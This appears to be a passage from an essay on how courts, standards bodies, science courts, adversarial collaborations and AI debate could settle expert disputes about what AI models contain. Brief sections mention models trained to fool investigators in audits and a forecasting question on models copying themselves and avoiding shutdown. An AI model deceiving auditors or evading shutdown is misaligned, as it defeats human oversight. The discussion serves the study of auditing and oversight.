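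Liu and Yang's study of the stroke models shows how to measure both kinds of error. They planted one flaw in each of 24 models, such as a risk factor that worked in reverse, and mixed in eight clean ones. They fixed the scoring rules and the answer key before the first run. GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, using queries alone. It also reported many other problems, and 15% of those that a program could check were not in the model. A judge who heard only about the 69 successes would have trusted the next problem it reported too much.

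### The lesson from fingerprints

Courts have already had to deal with a field whose experts were more confident than their evidence allowed. In 2016, a council of scientists that advised President Obama reviewed the matching of fingerprints, bullets, bite marks and similar traces. PCAST's *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), named after the council's initials, insisted that error rates must come from samples whose true source is known. A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit had testified to one error in 11 million cases, because the FBI knew of only one mistake in that many identifications. That assumed that every mistake had come to light. Proper tests gave much higher rates of false matches:

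| Study | Best estimate | Could be as high as |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints, FBI | 1 in 604 | 1 in 306 |
| Fingerprints, another crime laboratory | 1 in 24 | 1 in 18 |
| Firearms, Ames Laboratory | 1 in 66 | 1 in 46 |

For bite marks, the rate was typically above 10%.

Where a method depends on human judgment, PCAST called for testing many examiners on many samples with known answers and counting their errors. It repeated in an addendum that only this testing can show whether such a method works. Naming a feature and deciding whether a neuron has a single function both require this kind of judgment. Long experience of reading activations is not a substitute, because experts don't learn in ordinary work which of their readings were wrong.

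PCAST also wanted laboratories to slip test samples into examiners' normal work, as American officials test airport screeners by sending weapons through checkpoints, but in 2016 it thought that requiring this was not yet realistic. It wanted someone with no stake in the results to oversee testing, with good reason, since the president of a leading testing company had said that "easy tests are favored by the community".

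A court could do something similar with the hiring model by giving each side's expert ten models without saying which was the company's. A neutral engineer would have altered some of the others to mark women down and checked that the rest didn't. An expert who couldn't tell the altered models from the clean ones could say little about the company's model. But ten models would be too few to measure an error rate. An expert would have to examine about 60 clean models without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate was below 5%. Someone would need to test the method in general this way before the lawsuit.

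### Are planted traits too easy to find?

The main objection to these trials is that planted traits may be unrealistically easy to find. Minder and colleagues found that extra training on a narrow subject leaves traces in a model's activations even when the model is processing unrelated text. An AI agent with access to these traces was more than twice as good at identifying the general subject of the training as agents that could only chat with the model, and over 30 times better at identifying details. The researchers could mostly remove the traces by mixing unrelated text into the extra training. A trait picked up gradually from billions of scattered examples might not leave such obvious traces.

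Sheshadri and colleagues accept that their models may be easier to investigate than natural ones. Their results also varied with how the behaviours were trained into the models. For the same 14 behaviours, the average success rate across all the tools was 51.3% with the easiest type of training and 22.2% with the hardest. A success rate therefore means little unless the expert also says how the models acquired the behaviours.

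Planting a trait can also make it harder to find. Taylor and colleagues point out that a model trained to fool investigators may be harder to catch than one that went wrong by accident. A method that fails their trial might therefore still detect a problem that a developer introduced unintentionally.

PCAST dealt with the same problem in fingerprints by asking experts to show that the test samples resembled those in the case, since accuracy on clear prints is weak evidence of accuracy on smudged ones. For the hiring model, the right comparison depends on what the applicant alleges. If she says the company hid the bias on purpose, the experts should practise on models trained to hide one. If she says the model learned it from the company's past hiring decisions, an engineer could train some copies on those decisions and others on a corrected set, then swap words in the applications to check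 which copies mark women down. The bias would then have arisen in the way she alleges, and the engineer would still know which models had it.

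## How standards bodies settle disputed definitions and tests

When two experts count a neuron's functions differently, a judge can make them define their terms, but the next judge will have to do the same. A standards body can write one definition and one test method for everyone to use, but it does not decide whether a particular model has a property. A standard for extraction tests might fix the length of the passages, the number of attempts and the choice of controls, but someone else would still have to run the test on Llama.

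### From working draft to ballot

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write AI standards through a joint committee. Their members are national standards bodies, though companies supply many of the experts. If the committee took on a standard for memorization tests, it would go roughly like this:

1. A working group of experts writes a working draft. One expert might want passages of 50 tokens and another 100.
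2. The national bodies comment on a committee draft. The committee has to consider every comment and record what it did about it.
3. The committee's leaders judge whether there is consensus. ISO and IEC define this as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. It need not be unanimous, but the committee must try to reconcile conflicting arguments.
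4. The national bodies vote. The draft passes if at least two thirds of the committee's participating members vote for it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If thirty such members vote, eight noes block it. A no counts only if it comes with technical reasons.
5. A national body that objects to a decision can appeal to a higher level of the organization.
6. The members review the published standard at least every five years.

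The committee process gives opponents a hearing and allows for revision, but it does not check the method against ground truth, so a committee could agree unanimously on a test that misses half of all memorized passages.

### Are the weights enough?

The best-documented dispute over a definition in AI took place outside ISO and involved the Open Source Initiative (OSI), a non-profit that has maintained the definition of open source software for more than 25 years. That definition requires a program to come with its source code, in the form a programmer would prefer for modifying it. In October 2024, OSI published version 1.0 of a definition of open source AI. Everyone agreed that the weights had to be available, but they disagreed about whether people could study and change a model without its training data.

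The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* argues that training data is not source code. Engineers can reliably rebuild the Linux kernel from its source, but even a model's developers struggle to repeat a training run exactly. Developers also don't necessarily need the original data to modify a trained model. The Open Source Initiative's *Explaining the concept of Data information* describes legal problems with requiring the data. The Pile, the dataset behind the very open Pythia models, was taken down after an allegation of copyright infringement, though it appears to be legal to share in Japan. A definition that required the dataset might therefore make Pythia open source only in Japan.

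OSI therefore requires the training code and "data information", which must be detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system from the same or similar data. What the developer must provide depends on the data:

| Training data | What the developer must provide |
|---|---|
| Open: anyone may copy and reshare it | The data |
| Public: anyone can inspect it while it stays online | Full details of where to get it |
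| Obtainable, perhaps for a fee | Full details of where to get it |
| Unshareable, such as medical records | A detailed description |

Some critics thought the last three rows were too lenient, while others thought the definition was too strict. Slides from the OSPO Alliance (2025) record the objection that people have made thousands of new versions of Llama without its training code.

Those versions are good evidence that people can change a model without its training data, but studying a model can require the data itself. Researchers could measure how much of OLMo 2's apparent memorization was guessing because its developers had published its training data. A description of similar data would not have been enough. Some changes also require the data, such as removing a book. The surest way to do that is to retrain the model without the book, since "unlearning" methods may only hide its text.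 A "substantially equivalent" model trained on similar data might perform just as well but have memorized different passages, so it would be useless as evidence in a copyright case.

### How the Initiative decided

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) first proposed a process for defining "open source AI" that would end in 2025. OSI says its partners feared that the term would lose its meaning by then, or that EU regulators would write their own definition. OSI's board set a deadline of October 2024 and required the definition to come with examples of systems that met it.

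In February 2024, volunteers in four working groups, each studying one AI system, voted on which components people needed in order to use, study, modify and share it. According to *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, from the Open Source Initiative (OSI), a component was "required" if it received more than twice the average number of votes per component, and "likely required" if it received 1.5 to 2 times the average. Training datasets were rated only "maybe required". OSI says it then set an arbitrary cutoff below "likely required" to see whether a definition without datasets would include models that were clearly not open.

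Under the counting rule, if every volunteer had voted for every component, each component would have received exactly μ votes and none would have been required. The vote could therefore rank the components, but it couldn't show whether people thought the data were necessary. OSI describes the vote as a signal of priorities, which the public could then criticize.

Critics also objected to who had voted. Two of the eight members of the Llama 2 group worked for Meta, and only that group's ballot allowed votes of −1. A post on OSI's forum, *Proprietary Data Considered Harmful to Open Source AI*, alleges that this let Meta's employees cancel other people's votes and exclude training data. OSI calls the extra option an oversight. When someone pointed it out in September 2024, OSI recounted without the negative votes and got the same result.

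Volunteers then tried the draft definition on 13 systems. Most could not finish their reviews because they couldn't find the necessary documents. Pythia, OLMo, T5 and two models from the LLM360 project passed, while Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed. LLM360 reviewed its own models. While discussing a draft, OSI said that another model, Falcon, would fail even with a suitable licence because its developer did not share data information, but in its final list OSI said that Falcon would pass if its licence changed. The evidence or the wording may have changed in between, but two careful reviewers can also apply a phrase like "sufficiently detailed" differently.

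For the final version, OSI required endorsements from at least five people in each of six groups, such as developers, regulators and end users. This requirement could be met no matter how many people objected. Under the ISO definition of consensus, a committee would also have had to consider whether the opposition over training data was sustained and came from an important part of the interests concerned. FOSS Force's *Avoid OSAID* (2025) found two prominent critics still unconvinced a year later. One of them, Bruce Perens, had written the original definition of open source software.

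BigDATAwire's *OSI Open AI Definition Stops Short of Requiring Open Data* (2024) reports that OSI's chair, Carlo Piana, defended the process as "well-developed, thorough, inclusive and fair". In The New Stack's *The Case Against OSI's Open Source AI Definition* (2024), he also said that the definition could change as people learned more about what it takes to modify language models. According to Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness* (2024), the definition's main value is that it makes clear what is not open source AI. OSI will not certify individual models and says its published results are not certifications.

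### Debian puts off the question

Debian, a free operating system built by volunteers, admits software to its main archive only if it meets Debian's guidelines on software freedom. Mo Zhou, a Debian developer who had sat in OSI's Llama 2 group, wanted a stricter rule for models. Zhou's April 2025 proposal, set out in Debian's *General Resolution* (2025), would have kept a model out of the main archive if its developer withheld the original training data or training program. Eight other developers supported putting it to a vote. A rival text, *Counter-Proposal* (2025), also required developers to train a model only on works they had obtained legally and to honour those works' licences.

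In the discussion, developers disagreed about what Zhou's proposal meant. In *Debian debates AI models and the DFSG*, a reader's comment on the news site LWN, geofft (2025) points out that one developer thought the training data would have to be in Debian's archive, while another had not assumed this about an earlier draft. It was also unclear what would happen to a model trained on text that anyone can read but Debian may not redistribute.

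Zhou withdrew the proposal in May, saying the community was "underprepared to vote on this". Allbery (2025) agreed in *Re: withdrawing Proposal A*, and added that he too had thought about the question less thoroughly than he had believed.

In August 2026, Debian voted on whether its contributors may use AI tools. The winning option neither endorses nor prohibits the tools and holds contributors responsible for what they submit. It beat "none of the above" by 281 votes to 126, according to Debian's *General Resolution* (2026). Debian still has no rule on which models it can distribute, though it avoided a confused vote on that question. OSI met its deadline, but many in its own community reject the resulting definition.

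### Late standards in Europe

Unlike OSI's definition, some European standards have legal force. If the European Commission publishes a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, the standard becomes "harmonised", and the law presumes that a company following it meets the requirements it covers (a "presumption of conformity"). This presumption can help a company more than winning an argument between experts, because a regulator must then start by explaining why following the standard was not enough.

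Two private organizations, CEN and CENELEC, are writing the standards for the AI Act through a joint committee, JTC 21. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, records that they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Adam Leon Smith gives several reasons for the delays, including the complexity of the work, the need for consensus in an unusually large and diverse committee, and requirements that no existing international standard covered. The EU has since postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, some to December 2027 and the rest to August 2028, partly because the standards were not ready.

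CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that a small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to have the key standards ready by the end of 2026. The law firm CMS reports that the measures also cut the number of stages before publication, and that several committee members warned this could undermine consensus.

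By late October 2026, the only harmonised standard published for the Act was EN 18286, on quality management. *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (Ingenieros.es, 2026) dates the Commission's announcement to 19 October. The standard covers how a company organizes its work and gives no method for finding out what is in a model's weights. The Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models such as GPT-6 or Claude. It refers their developers to a code of practice, which does not give them a presumption of conformity.

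The European Commission checks each standard before giving it legal force. It described its checklist in a February 2026 reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Tests should be reproducible, and the wording should leave no room for arbitrary choices. A phrase like "sufficiently detailed information" would probably have trouble passing. When officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, they found problems with the level of detail, the scope, and how the standards fitted together. The Commission also rejected an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, as a way to meet the AI Act's quality management rules, partly because it uses "risk" in a different sense. In ISO's management standards, risk is broadly the effect of uncertainty on an organization's objectives, while in the AI Act it is the probability and severity of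 harm, so a company could manage risks to its own objectives well and still expose the public to harm.

### Who writes the drafts

The Ombudsman's inquiry followed a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. The group had counted 143 members of JTC 21 and found that 55% represented companies or consultancies and 9% represented civil society, according to *Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns*. The Commission cites a survey launched within the committee in March 2025, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

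Both counts could be right. Moving about eight of the 143 from "consultancy" to "independent" would turn one majority into the other. Outsiders can't check, because the committee does not publish its members' affiliations and its code of conduct restricts participants from revealing them. The Commission says it can't see the affiliations either, only which national body appointed each expert.

The Commission defends industry's central role by arguing that the work needs technical expertise and that companies are the main users of the standards. It also points out that the EU funds groups representing consumers, workers, small businesses and the environment, and that the small-business group leads the working group on risk and quality management. National bodies cast the final votes, which limits what an industry majority among the experts can do. But the experts write the draft, and a national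 delegate who sees it late can do little more than object.

The Commission's case is weaker on secrecy. In 2024, the EU's Court of Justice held that the public has a right to see harmonised standards because they are part of EU law. The Commission argues that this right does not extend to drafts and minutes, whose disclosure it says would harm CEN and CENELEC commercially. The European Ombudsman's letter of April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, notes that the Court did not decide that point. The Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* followed on 27 November 2026. Anyone can comment on a draft during the public enquiry, but without the minutes it is hard to know why the committee rejected an alternative test. OSI's voting error was discovered because its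 ballots were public, and a similar error in JTC 21 could easily go unnoticed.

### No standard test for memorization

No standards body appears to have published a test that could settle whether a model has memorized a given text. The ISO and IEC series on testing AI includes a general overview, ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 (2025), but general testing advice does not establish how many prompts must fail before a tester can conclude that the model has not memorized the text.

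The *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses "data memorization" to mean models revealing personal or sensitive information from their training data when someone attacks them. It recommends that organizations test whether an attacker can make a model output its training data, but doesn't specify a passage length, number of attempts or controls. Its description is also narrower than the research definitions, which cover text that isn't sensitive, such as song lyrics. In January 2026, NIST published draft guidance on running automated benchmarks on language models and reporting the results. NIST invites public comments on such drafts but decides the final text itself, without a ballot, and following it is voluntary. This process is faster than ISO's, but it gives opponents less power to block a mistake.

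A committee could help without first settling what counts as memorization, by requiring every tester to report the model version, prefix and target lengths, decoding procedure, number of attempts, controls and failures. Experts who disagree about how much of *The Da Vinci Code* Llama memorized could probably accept the same reporting form. This standard would also stay useful longer than a fixed threshold, which better extraction methods could make obsolete before the committee's next review.

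### How a standard reaches a judge

A presumption of conformity covers only the requirements the standard was written for. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court of Justice considered a dispute over stone used to build a youth centre in Dublin. It held that the harmonised standard for such stone was part of EU law but did not bind an Irish court deciding whether the supplier had broken its contract. Similarly, a developer that followed a harmonised standard under the AI Act could still lose a copyright case over the contents of its weights.

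Judges can also use a standard to assess an expert's work without being experts in the field themselves. One of the *Daubert* factors is whether standards control how experts use a method. In *Fireman's Fund v. Canon* (2005), two experts blamed a photocopier for a fire and said that they had followed NFPA 921, an American guide to fire investigation. A federal appeals court compared their work with the guide's recommendations and upheld the exclusion of their testimony because they had not applied the guide reliably.

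A similar guide for extraction tests would let a judge ask whether an expert had run controls or left out failed prompts. But it could also give a poor method undue credibility. If a committee had standardized greedy decoding in 2021, a judge might have trusted an expert's finding of "no memorization" because the test followed the standard. The other side should therefore be free to show that a better test gives a different answer, and the committee should publish its recommended method's error rates, measured on models whose contents it knows.

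## Science courts, adversarial collaboration and debate

Experts can write a standard test only once they broadly agree on how to test, and on many questions about AI models they don't. An adjudicator who needs an answer sooner has to learn what they can from the experts' disagreement. Scientists have tried to help with this since the 1960s, first by proposing a court of scientific fact, later through experiments that rivals design together, and most recently through debates between AI models.

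### A court that would rule only on facts

In 1967, the American physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed an "institution for scientific judgment," which became known as the science court. He worried that scientists who advised the government mixed their findings with their politics. The court would separate the scientific part of a decision from the political part, keep the judges separate from the advocates, and publish its findings.

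In 1976, a presidential task force that Kantrowitz chaired recommended trying this as an experiment. The court's only job, as Kantrowitz (1977), in *Science Court Experiment*, described it, would be to determine the state of scientific fact for an important and controversial public decision. A case would go roughly like this:

1. The organisers choose a dispute in which the government has a decision to make.
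2. Each side has a case manager, who gathers its evidence and argues for it.
3. Scientists from neighbouring fields, with no stake in the dispute, act as judges.
4. Each side lists the factual statements it relies on, and the other says which of them it accepts.
5. The case managers question each other's evidence on the statements still in dispute.
6. The judges publish what they think is known and unknown. They make no recommendation about policy.

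*Proposed Science Court*, a law review article, defends a science court whose findings would stand only until new evidence arose. Such findings would suit AI better than an ordinary judgment, which is meant to be final.

Critics replied that facts and values cannot be fully separated. Suppose the judges find "no good evidence" that a power line harms the people living under it. To reach that finding, they had to decide how strong the evidence must be, which depends partly on who suffers if they are wrong. Someone also chose to ask about the line's health effects rather than whether anyone needed it. Critics also feared that the public would treat a ruling on the facts as the policy decision.

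In the late 1970s, the governor of Minnesota offered a science court to farmers who were fighting a high-voltage line across their land. The farmers wanted it to consider more than health and safety, and the two sides never agreed on terms. No federal agency held a full trial of the idea either. A little over 25 years after Kantrowitz first proposed the court, *The Science Court Is Dead*, the introduction to a symposium on it, wrote that "the marketplace for social innovation has so far largely rejected" it. One likely reason is that taking part was voluntary, and a side that expects to lose on the facts, or that cares mostly about something else, gains little by doing so.

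The critics' objection limits what a science court could settle more than it refutes the idea. Scientific judges could confirm both figures for how much of *The Da Vinci Code* Llama has memorized, but to say which one matters they would have to decide how much effort to extract the text is realistic. A joint statement by the parties' experts can separate the factual question from that judgment at much lower cost, which may be another reason why few people regret the lack of a science court.

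### Rivals who agree on the test first

In an adversarial collaboration, scientists with opposing theories design an experiment together. Before they see the results, they write down what each theory predicts and which outcomes would count against it. An agreed experiment in a lawsuit would work similarly, except that a judge could pressure a reluctant side.

One of the largest adversarial collaborations tested two theories of consciousness. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people consciously see something when a network in the brain, especially the prefrontal cortex at the front, broadcasts the information widely. According to integrated information theory, consciousness is a network's ability to influence itself, and its supporters think the relevant network is mainly at the back of the brain. Supporters of both theories joined neutral researchers in the Cogitate Consortium.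 Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) published the plan, *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*, four months before the group announced its results.

Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues reported the experiment in *Nature* in 2025 (*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*). They showed 256 people faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. They scanned 120 participants with fMRI, which tracks blood flow, and 102 with magnetoencephalography, which records the brain's magnetic fields. The other 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains. The neutral researchers collected and analysed the data without the theories' supporters.

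| Question | Integrated information theory | Workspace theory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where can a decoder read what the person sees? | Best at the back; adding the front doesn't help | The front as well | Face or object: both. Which way a face points: clearly only at the back. Adding the front didn't help |
| What happens while the picture stays on screen? | Activity at the back lasts as long as the picture | The front responds when the picture appears and again when it disappears | 25 of 657 electrodes at the back tracked the duration; none of 655 at the front showed the predicted double response |
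| Which areas synchronise? | Areas within the back, throughout | Front and back, briefly | The registered measure supported neither; a second, exploratory one found brief links of both kinds |

Both theories made predictions that failed, but the evidence for the two main failures is not equally strong. The analysis that found no double response at the front of the brain did find one in ten electrodes elsewhere, so it could detect the pattern. The national anthems in the proposed memorization test are included for the same reason, to show that the test can detect memorization. The evidence against sustained synchrony at the back of the brain is weaker, because only 12 electrodes were in the relevant early visual areas, compared with 472 at the front.

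The criteria for passing were also lenient. Integrated information theory passed the test on duration because some kinds of information lasted as long as the picture, although information about which way a face was pointing faded after half a second. Its supporters had registered the decoding test as non-critical because their theory concerns what a network does to itself rather than what an outsider can read from it. Experts who disagree about probes in a language model could likewise declare, before anyone runs a probe, whether they consider the result critical to their position.

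### The quarrel afterwards

Ferrante and colleagues declined to announce a winner and invited readers to weigh the evidence. By then the dispute was almost two years old. The New York Times (2025) reports that Hakwan Lau, a neuroscientist with a theory of his own, reviewed the group's paper for *Nature* in July 2023. He objected that the group had not specified carefully enough where in the brain it would test each prediction. He then helped write an open letter, signed by 124 experts, that called integrated information theory pseudoscience. A later commentary, *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?* (IIT Concerned, Klincewicz and colleagues, 2025), argued that the theory's core claims are untestable even in principle. Giulio Tononi, who developed the theory, and his colleagues replied that the letter "had much fervor and little fact".

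Supporters of the two theories also found reasons to keep them. Defenders of workspace theory argued in *GNW theoretical framework* that the experiment had confirmed several of their key predictions. They said it could not test the most central ones, about how conscious processing differs from unconscious processing, because every picture was clearly visible. But leading supporters had endorsed a design that used only visible pictures and had agreed in advance how heavily each prediction should count. That agreement did not ensure that the experiment would test the predictions most important to the theory.

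Supporters of integrated information theory blamed the small number of electrodes and suggested that the synchrony might occur at lower frequencies. They also pointed out that the analysts had relaxed a registered rule for choosing electrodes. Ferrante and colleagues had reported that the stricter rule gave similar results, but the change still gave the losing side another argument.

Some weak tests may be hard to avoid in adversarial collaborations. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, from another such collaboration on consciousness, explains that an experiment about which every theory makes a prediction can be a compromise that tests only peripheral claims. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* notes that some other theories share workspace theory's prediction about the prefrontal cortex, so a result there can't distinguish workspace theory from them.

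Adversarial collaborations are probably better judged by whether they inform outsiders than by whether they convert the rivals. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that when scholars who had taken part in them were asked whether anyone had changed their beliefs, about 34% described some change, 24% described none and 41% gave a complicated answer. The neuroscientist Anil Seth told The New York Times that the best one can hope for is that "other people may change their minds". An adjudicator, or anyone else with no stake in either theory, can now see that a clear prediction about the prefrontal cortex failed in a test that could have confirmed it, whatever the theory's supporters say about how much the failure matters.

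The group began planning in 2018 and published in 2025, which would be far too slow for most disputes about AI. The plan for a follow-up in monkeys and mice, where researchers can record from the brain in more detail, appeared only in February 2026, as *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026). Experiments on a language model should be much quicker because the experimenter can record every activation, change any of them and run the same input again. Most of the time would go into agreeing on the test.

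### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

Adversarial collaboration is harder when no experiment can settle the question soon. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The institute defined this as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Eleven participants were sceptics, including nine "superforecasters" with excellent records in forecasting contests, and the other eleven were experts concerned about AI risk.

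The participants read background material, argued online and met opponents on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives these median estimates of the risk:

| | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

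Little of even this small shift came from the arguments. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them credited the way governments and the public had begun to respond to AI. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, because each group could summarise the other's best arguments well. But the organisers had chosen people who disagreed strongly, so the result may not show how less committed listeners would have responded.

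The organisers also asked participants to find cruxes, questions with answers by 2030 that would change their minds about 2100. The participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas and produced forecasts on the best 33. If U is the catastrophe and C is the event in the question, a consistent forecaster's estimates must satisfy

P(U) = P(C) × P(U | C) + P(not C) × P(U | not C).

For example, someone who puts the risk at 25% might see a 20% chance of a reassuring event that would lower their estimate to 6.2%. If the event doesn't happen, the estimate must rise to 29.7%, since 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25. The rule limits sceptics even more, because someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising their estimate to 1%.

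One of the best questions was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find before 2030 that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The answer should narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Questions about AI's near-term economic effects should narrow it less. The sceptics' top questions concerned lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power, while the concerned group cared more about progress in making AI safe.

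Much of the disagreement was about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The groups gave similar chances of some very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, 40% among the concerned and 30% among the sceptics. The concerned participants were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps.

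Most of the project's questions won't have answers until 2030. The break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 are not enough to answer the METR question, which also depends on whether a model can copy itself and avoid being shut down. The larger 2022 tournament, from which the institute recruited the sceptics, provides better data. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had answers. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an outcome that superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

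That counts against the superforecasters on the speed of AI progress, but it doesn't settle the argument about catastrophe. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the more accurate forecasters did not hold systematically different views on long-term risk. Goldman's advice to look at an expert's track record is hard to follow here because it means using a three-year record to judge a claim that covers nearly eighty years.

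### Debating a story the judge can't read

An outsider might learn more from two experts attacking each other's answers than from one expert alone. In 2018, researchers at OpenAI proposed using this method to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two systems would debate and a person would judge. As in cross-examination, each side would benefit from exposing the other's mistakes.

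Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested this with a reading quiz. Two copies of a language model read a science-fiction story of roughly 5,000 words and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge, who was either a person or another model, saw the debate but not the story. The debaters could quote from the story, and a program marked the quotations that matched the text. Some judges instead heard a single adviser, who argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong one half the time. Others had no help. Their accuracy was:

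| The judge had | Human judges | Model judges |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 60% | 48% |
| One adviser | 78% | 54% |
| Two debaters | 88% | 76% |

The debaters were copies of one model, so their credentials were identical. Brewer expected a non-expert in roughly that position to do no better than chance, but the human judges were right 88% of the time. However, Brewer was thinking of sincere experts, and unlike his novices, these judges had quotations they knew to be genuine.

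Khan and colleagues also made the models more persuasive by having them write up to 16 versions of each argument and use the one that another model found most convincing. This made judges more accurate when they heard a debate but less accurate when they heard a single adviser. An adjudicator who hears only a developer's expert therefore has more reason to worry as that expert gets more persuasive. However, both debaters improved equally in these experiments, and the two sides in a lawsuit may not.

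Letting human judges question the debaters did not make the judges more accurate. It was more useful to discard answers in which the judge was less than 75% confident. This left 65% of the answers, and 94% of those were right. A court could treat low confidence as a reason to order another test or to decide the issue on the burden of proof.

Other experiments have had mixed results. Earlier studies found that one or two rounds of written argument did not help people answer hard reading questions. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) also tested debate on mathematics, coding and logic, using models as judges. On every type of task, the judges were more accurate after a debate than after hearing from a single adviser assigned at random to argue for the right or wrong answer. They also did better with debate than on their own when the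 debaters had a text that the judges lacked, but not consistently on the other tasks.

Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose human judges who already had views on COVID-19. This setup is closer to a real dispute, in which the judge may arrive with an opinion. Debates helped these judges assess factual claims better than a single adviser did, but people who began with mainstream beliefs gained more than sceptics.

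A dishonest debater can also make an argument so long and complicated that it contains a mistake neither side can find. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) proved in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* that, under certain assumptions, different debate rules let an honest debater win anyway. A proof can't show how well human judges would do under those rules.

### Judging without an answer key

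The reading quiz was easier to judge than most disputes about AI models. Khan and colleagues used only questions on which every reader with enough time had chosen the same answer and called it unambiguous. The judge also knew that one of the two answers was right, whereas in a dispute about a model, both experts may be wrong or may be answering different questions.

The verified quotations also mattered because, as Khan and colleagues point out, a debater could otherwise invent a story in which the wrong answer was correct. An expert who claims that Llama contains a passage can offer similar evidence by supplying a prompt and settings that anyone can run. The claim that a pattern of activations represents a goal can't be checked this way, because a judge who confirms the activation values still can't confirm what they represent.

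Both debaters had also read the whole story. In a lawsuit, often only the developer has the weights, logs and training data, so its opponent can't cite the evidence that would expose a false claim. A debate under those conditions may mostly favor the side with access.

Judging is even harder when nobody knows the right answer. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026), models chose between two AI safety proposals in each of 92 pairs. The best model matched experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Random guessing would match at least 60% of the labels about 4% of the time, and the chance that at least one of several models would do so by guessing is higher.

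The labels are also only experts' opinions. If people match them about three times in four, reasonable people probably disagree about some of them, and a model that matched every label would show only that its choices reflect those experts' taste. Such a test can't show whether a debate would lead a judge to the better proposal or just to the more popular one.

Researchers can test debate on disputes about what a model contains by planting traits in some models, as in the blind trials of auditing methods, so that the right answers are known. Two opposing experts with full access to the models could then argue before a judge who can't inspect them. Counting how often the judge was right, separately for altered and clean models, would measure debate's error rate on the kind of question adjudicators face.
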